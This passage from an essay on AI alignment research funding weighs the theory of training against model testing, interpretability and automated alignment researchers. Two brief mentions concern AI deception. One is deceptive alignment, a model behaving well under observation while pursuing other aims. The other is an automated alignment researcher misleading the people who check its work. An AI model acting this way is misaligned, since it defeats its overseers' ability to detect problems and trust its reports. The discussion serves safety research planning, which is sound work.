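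The same reasoning favours work on dispositions. Companies have strong commercial reasons to study learning rates and scaling, but weaker ones to study rare or hidden behaviour that customers may never notice. An outside researcher therefore adds more by studying such behaviour. Of the ten open directions, those on optimizers, hyperparameters and scaling exponents would mostly make training more efficient. Those on natural data, the definition of features and the similarity of representations are more likely to help people understand what a model has learned, though they could also improve capabilities.

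Imbue supports the research for a different reason. It believes predictable engineering would make AI easier to build openly and harder to monopolise. Whether that is a benefit depends on which one fears more, concentrated power or the spread of dangerous systems.

### Other uses of the same money

Money spent on theory could instead pay for tests of finished models. Testing already changes decisions, as when OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It doesn't require understanding how a model came to behave as it does. But testing is weak against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes standard behavioural safety measures as unreliable against it.

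Interpretability researchers disagree about how much theory they need. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that wants a full explanation of networks and a pragmatic camp that wants targeted interventions. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved to the pragmatic approach in 2025. LawrenceC offers some evidence for that approach. Toy models of how networks pack many concepts into few dimensions led to sparse autoencoders, and at least one leading company uses a variant in production. He considers those toy models arguably more productive than all of deep learning theory, even though their mathematics is much simpler.

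The evidence for interpretability is also limited. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss. Those are the failures for which developers most need an alternative to testing.

A third option is to build AI systems that do alignment research. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human-level ability, and disbanded the team in 2024. The approach makes more sense as systems improve, and could eventually produce theory more cheaply than people can. But people would have to check the results, and an automated researcher with unwanted dispositions could mislead them.

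Theory of training also has funders whose main concern is not alignment. Simon and colleagues name an AI institute of the US National Science Foundation and a Simons Foundation collaboration as supporters of the physics of learning. Imbue funds Simon's own research. A grant for work on scaling exponents or infinite limits would add to research these funders already support.

An alignment funder would probably get more from work that these programmes are less likely to cover, such as running one pipeline's stages in different orders and forecasting the model's dispositions before each run. Such experiments are affordable with small models, and testers and interpretability researchers could use the results even if no general theory followed. The case for large grants is much weaker at present. It would improve if a theory correctly predicted how SFT or reinforcement learning would change a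 disposition in a model its authors had not yet trained.
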